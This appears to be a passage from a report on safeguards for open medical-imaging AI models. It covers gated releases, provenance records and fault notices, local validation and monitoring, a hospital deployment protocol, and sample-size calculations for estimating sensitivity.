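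Most gates check very little. On Hugging Face, users often have to share only a username and email address, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Alkaeed and colleagues counted gates but did not measure whether any had prevented misuse. Even so, a gate gives the developer a list of people to contact when something goes wrong.

In a staged release, the developer gives the weights to a few chosen groups first and to everybody later. Google could have sent MedGemma's weights to five or six hospitals and asked each to compare its scores with the published ones. One of them might have found the missing token before the public release, but this is far from certain, because Google called the loss of performance subtle. A delay does little harm compared with a fault in weights that no one can recall. However, the developer chooses the testers and may leave out its critics.

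### Authors' statements about their own models

Researchers who release a backbone often add a short statement about its risks. Assefa and colleagues judge that their 3D encoders are not high-risk and note that their benchmark results are not clinical validation. *OpenMidnight* (2026) calls its open pathology backbone "a research model, not a validated diagnostic system". Both statements are accurate, but neither requires the reader to do anything. A judgement that an encoder is not high-risk also can't cover the tools that other people build on it.

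*Nanopath* (2026), about an open project for training pathology models cheaply, is more useful. It warns that readers may mistake benchmark gains for clinical readiness and, less obviously, that researchers may keep tuning their models to a weak test. It lists measures that an outsider can verify, such as numbered versions of the test protocol, independent reruns, and disclosure of any overlap between training and test data.

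### Version records and fault notices

After release, the developer's main remaining safeguard is to tell users about faults. In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) tried to trace one such problem by hand, starting with PLIP. This pathology model was trained on images from Twitter and 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. PLIP's developers had not filtered rigorously for such material, so the model's training data may have included some. Twitter had also changed its rules on the use of its data.

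Wang and colleagues found four published medical models that depended on PLIP. Checking each took at least two hours, and the whole search took more than 60 hours, because they had to read papers and model cards in many different formats. Just identifying who should receive a warning can therefore take a lot of work. Wang and colleagues did not show that any of the four models gave worse diagnoses.

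One proposed safeguard is the unified model record, a machine-readable file that lists a model's version, its test results, and the models and data it came from. If every developer kept one, a program could trace which models were built from a flawed one and warn their owners, much as programming tools warn developers about insecure components. The team that proposed the record had published more than 50 of them by 2024.

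Such a system works only if developers name the parent model. Almost half of the compact models that Lu and colleagues examined don't, so an automatic warning would miss them. It would also miss most tools that hospitals build for themselves, because these usually appear in no public list. To be warned, a hospital has to download the model through the gate and give an address that somebody reads.

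A useful fault notice would state which versions have the fault and from what dates, how users can tell whether they have an affected version, which uses the fault affects, and how much it reduces accuracy. Google's note on MedGemma's missing token did not give the size of the drop in accuracy, so a hospital reading it would know that it had to retest its tool, but not whether to switch the tool off in the meantime.

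### Local tests and monitoring

Testing on local patients has the best evidence of any safeguard, because it has repeatedly changed what people believed about a tool. In the silent trial of EAGLE, the strictest cut-offs let fewer patients skip the rapid test than expected from past cases. Rakaee and colleagues found the gap for Asian patients by testing on new patients from another hospital. None of the documents described above would have revealed either result. The announcements about DeepSeek in China suggest that many hospitals skip this step or don't report it.

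Accuracy can also fall after a model passes a test. De Almeida and colleagues therefore propose a shared framework in which hospitals validate models on their own data and keep training them, so that everyone knows when and why a model needs an update. Hospitals could start validating now. Continuous training is harder because someone has to test the model again after every update, and small hospitals would struggle to keep up.

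One form of monitoring needs no labels. At the rate of disease in the earlier example, the collapsed-lung tool flags about 214 of every 1,000 emergency patients. Chance alone would make the count vary, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.214 × 0.786) ≈ 13

A count below about 175 or above about 253, which is more than three standard deviations from 214, would be a good reason to look for a cause. If a new scanner lowered every score, the change would probably show up in the count within a week or two in a busy department. The count would not change if the tool flagged the usual number of patients but the wrong ones, so a radiologist still has to compare a sample of flags with the final diagnoses.

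### A protocol for a hospital

A hospital that wants to build a tool on an open backbone could work through these steps:

1. **Write down the use.** State which patients, which scanners, who sees the flag and what they will do with it. List the expected failures and a pass mark for each.
2. **Read the terms.** Check that the licence allows use on patients, and allows sharing if other hospitals may want the tool.
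3. **Fix the file.** Download it from the developer's own page and record the version, the date and the checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Sign up for notices.
4. **Repeat a published test.** If the score differs noticeably from the developer's, look for a fault in the file or in the preparation of the images.
5. **Build the tool and a simpler rival.** Train both on the same patients. If the simpler one does as well, use it.
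6. **Test on new local patients.** Choose the threshold on one group of patients, then measure sensitivity and specificity on another. Report each scanner and each large patient group separately.
7. **Run the tool silently.** Compare its flags with the radiologists' reports for at least several weeks, and note every film that it failed to process.
8. **Go live with a way back.** Name one person who can switch the tool off, watch the weekly count of flags, and repeat steps 4 and 6 after any change to the backbone, the scanner or the software.

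The fourth step takes an afternoon if the test data are public. The sixth takes longest, because someone has to find enough confirmed cases.

### How many cases the local test needs

Suppose the tool's true sensitivity is p and the hospital tests it on n patients who have a collapsed lung. In about 95% of such tests, the measured sensitivity falls within a margin d of the true one, where

d = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

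Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139. The same formula works for specificity if n is the number of patients without the condition.

| Aim | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points | 139 with a collapsed lung |
| Estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 2 points | 865 with a collapsed lung |
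| Estimate a specificity of 80% to within 5 points | 246 without one |
| Show that sensitivity is above 85%, if it is really 90% | About 360 with a collapsed lung |

The last row applies if the hospital also wants to rule out a detection rate it considers too low, here 85% or less. With 139 cases, the margin of error for a tool that truly catches 90% would still extend below 85% about half the time. With about 360 cases, the hospital would have an 80% chance of ruling out such a low rate.

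These are numbers of patients, so two films of the same person count once. They also depend on the confirmed diagnosis being right. Two radiologists should read each film without seeing the tool's score, and a CT scan, if available, can settle disagreements.

If 2% of emergency patients have a collapsed lung, the hospital would have to follow about 7,000 of them to collect 139 cases, which would take seven months in a department that X-rays 1,000 patients a month. It would be faster to pick confirmed cases from the archive. These give a fair estimate of sensitivity if the hospital includes every case from a given period, even the small and doubtful ones, but they don't show how often a flag will be right, because that depends on the local rate of disease.

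The hospital in the earlier example had only 50 positive test films, and the tool caught 45 of them, or 90%. The formula gives a margin of about eight points either way, but a more accurate method for small samples gives a range of 79% to 96% for the true sensitivity. Before anyone relies on the flags, the hospital should ask whether the tool would still be worth using at 79%.
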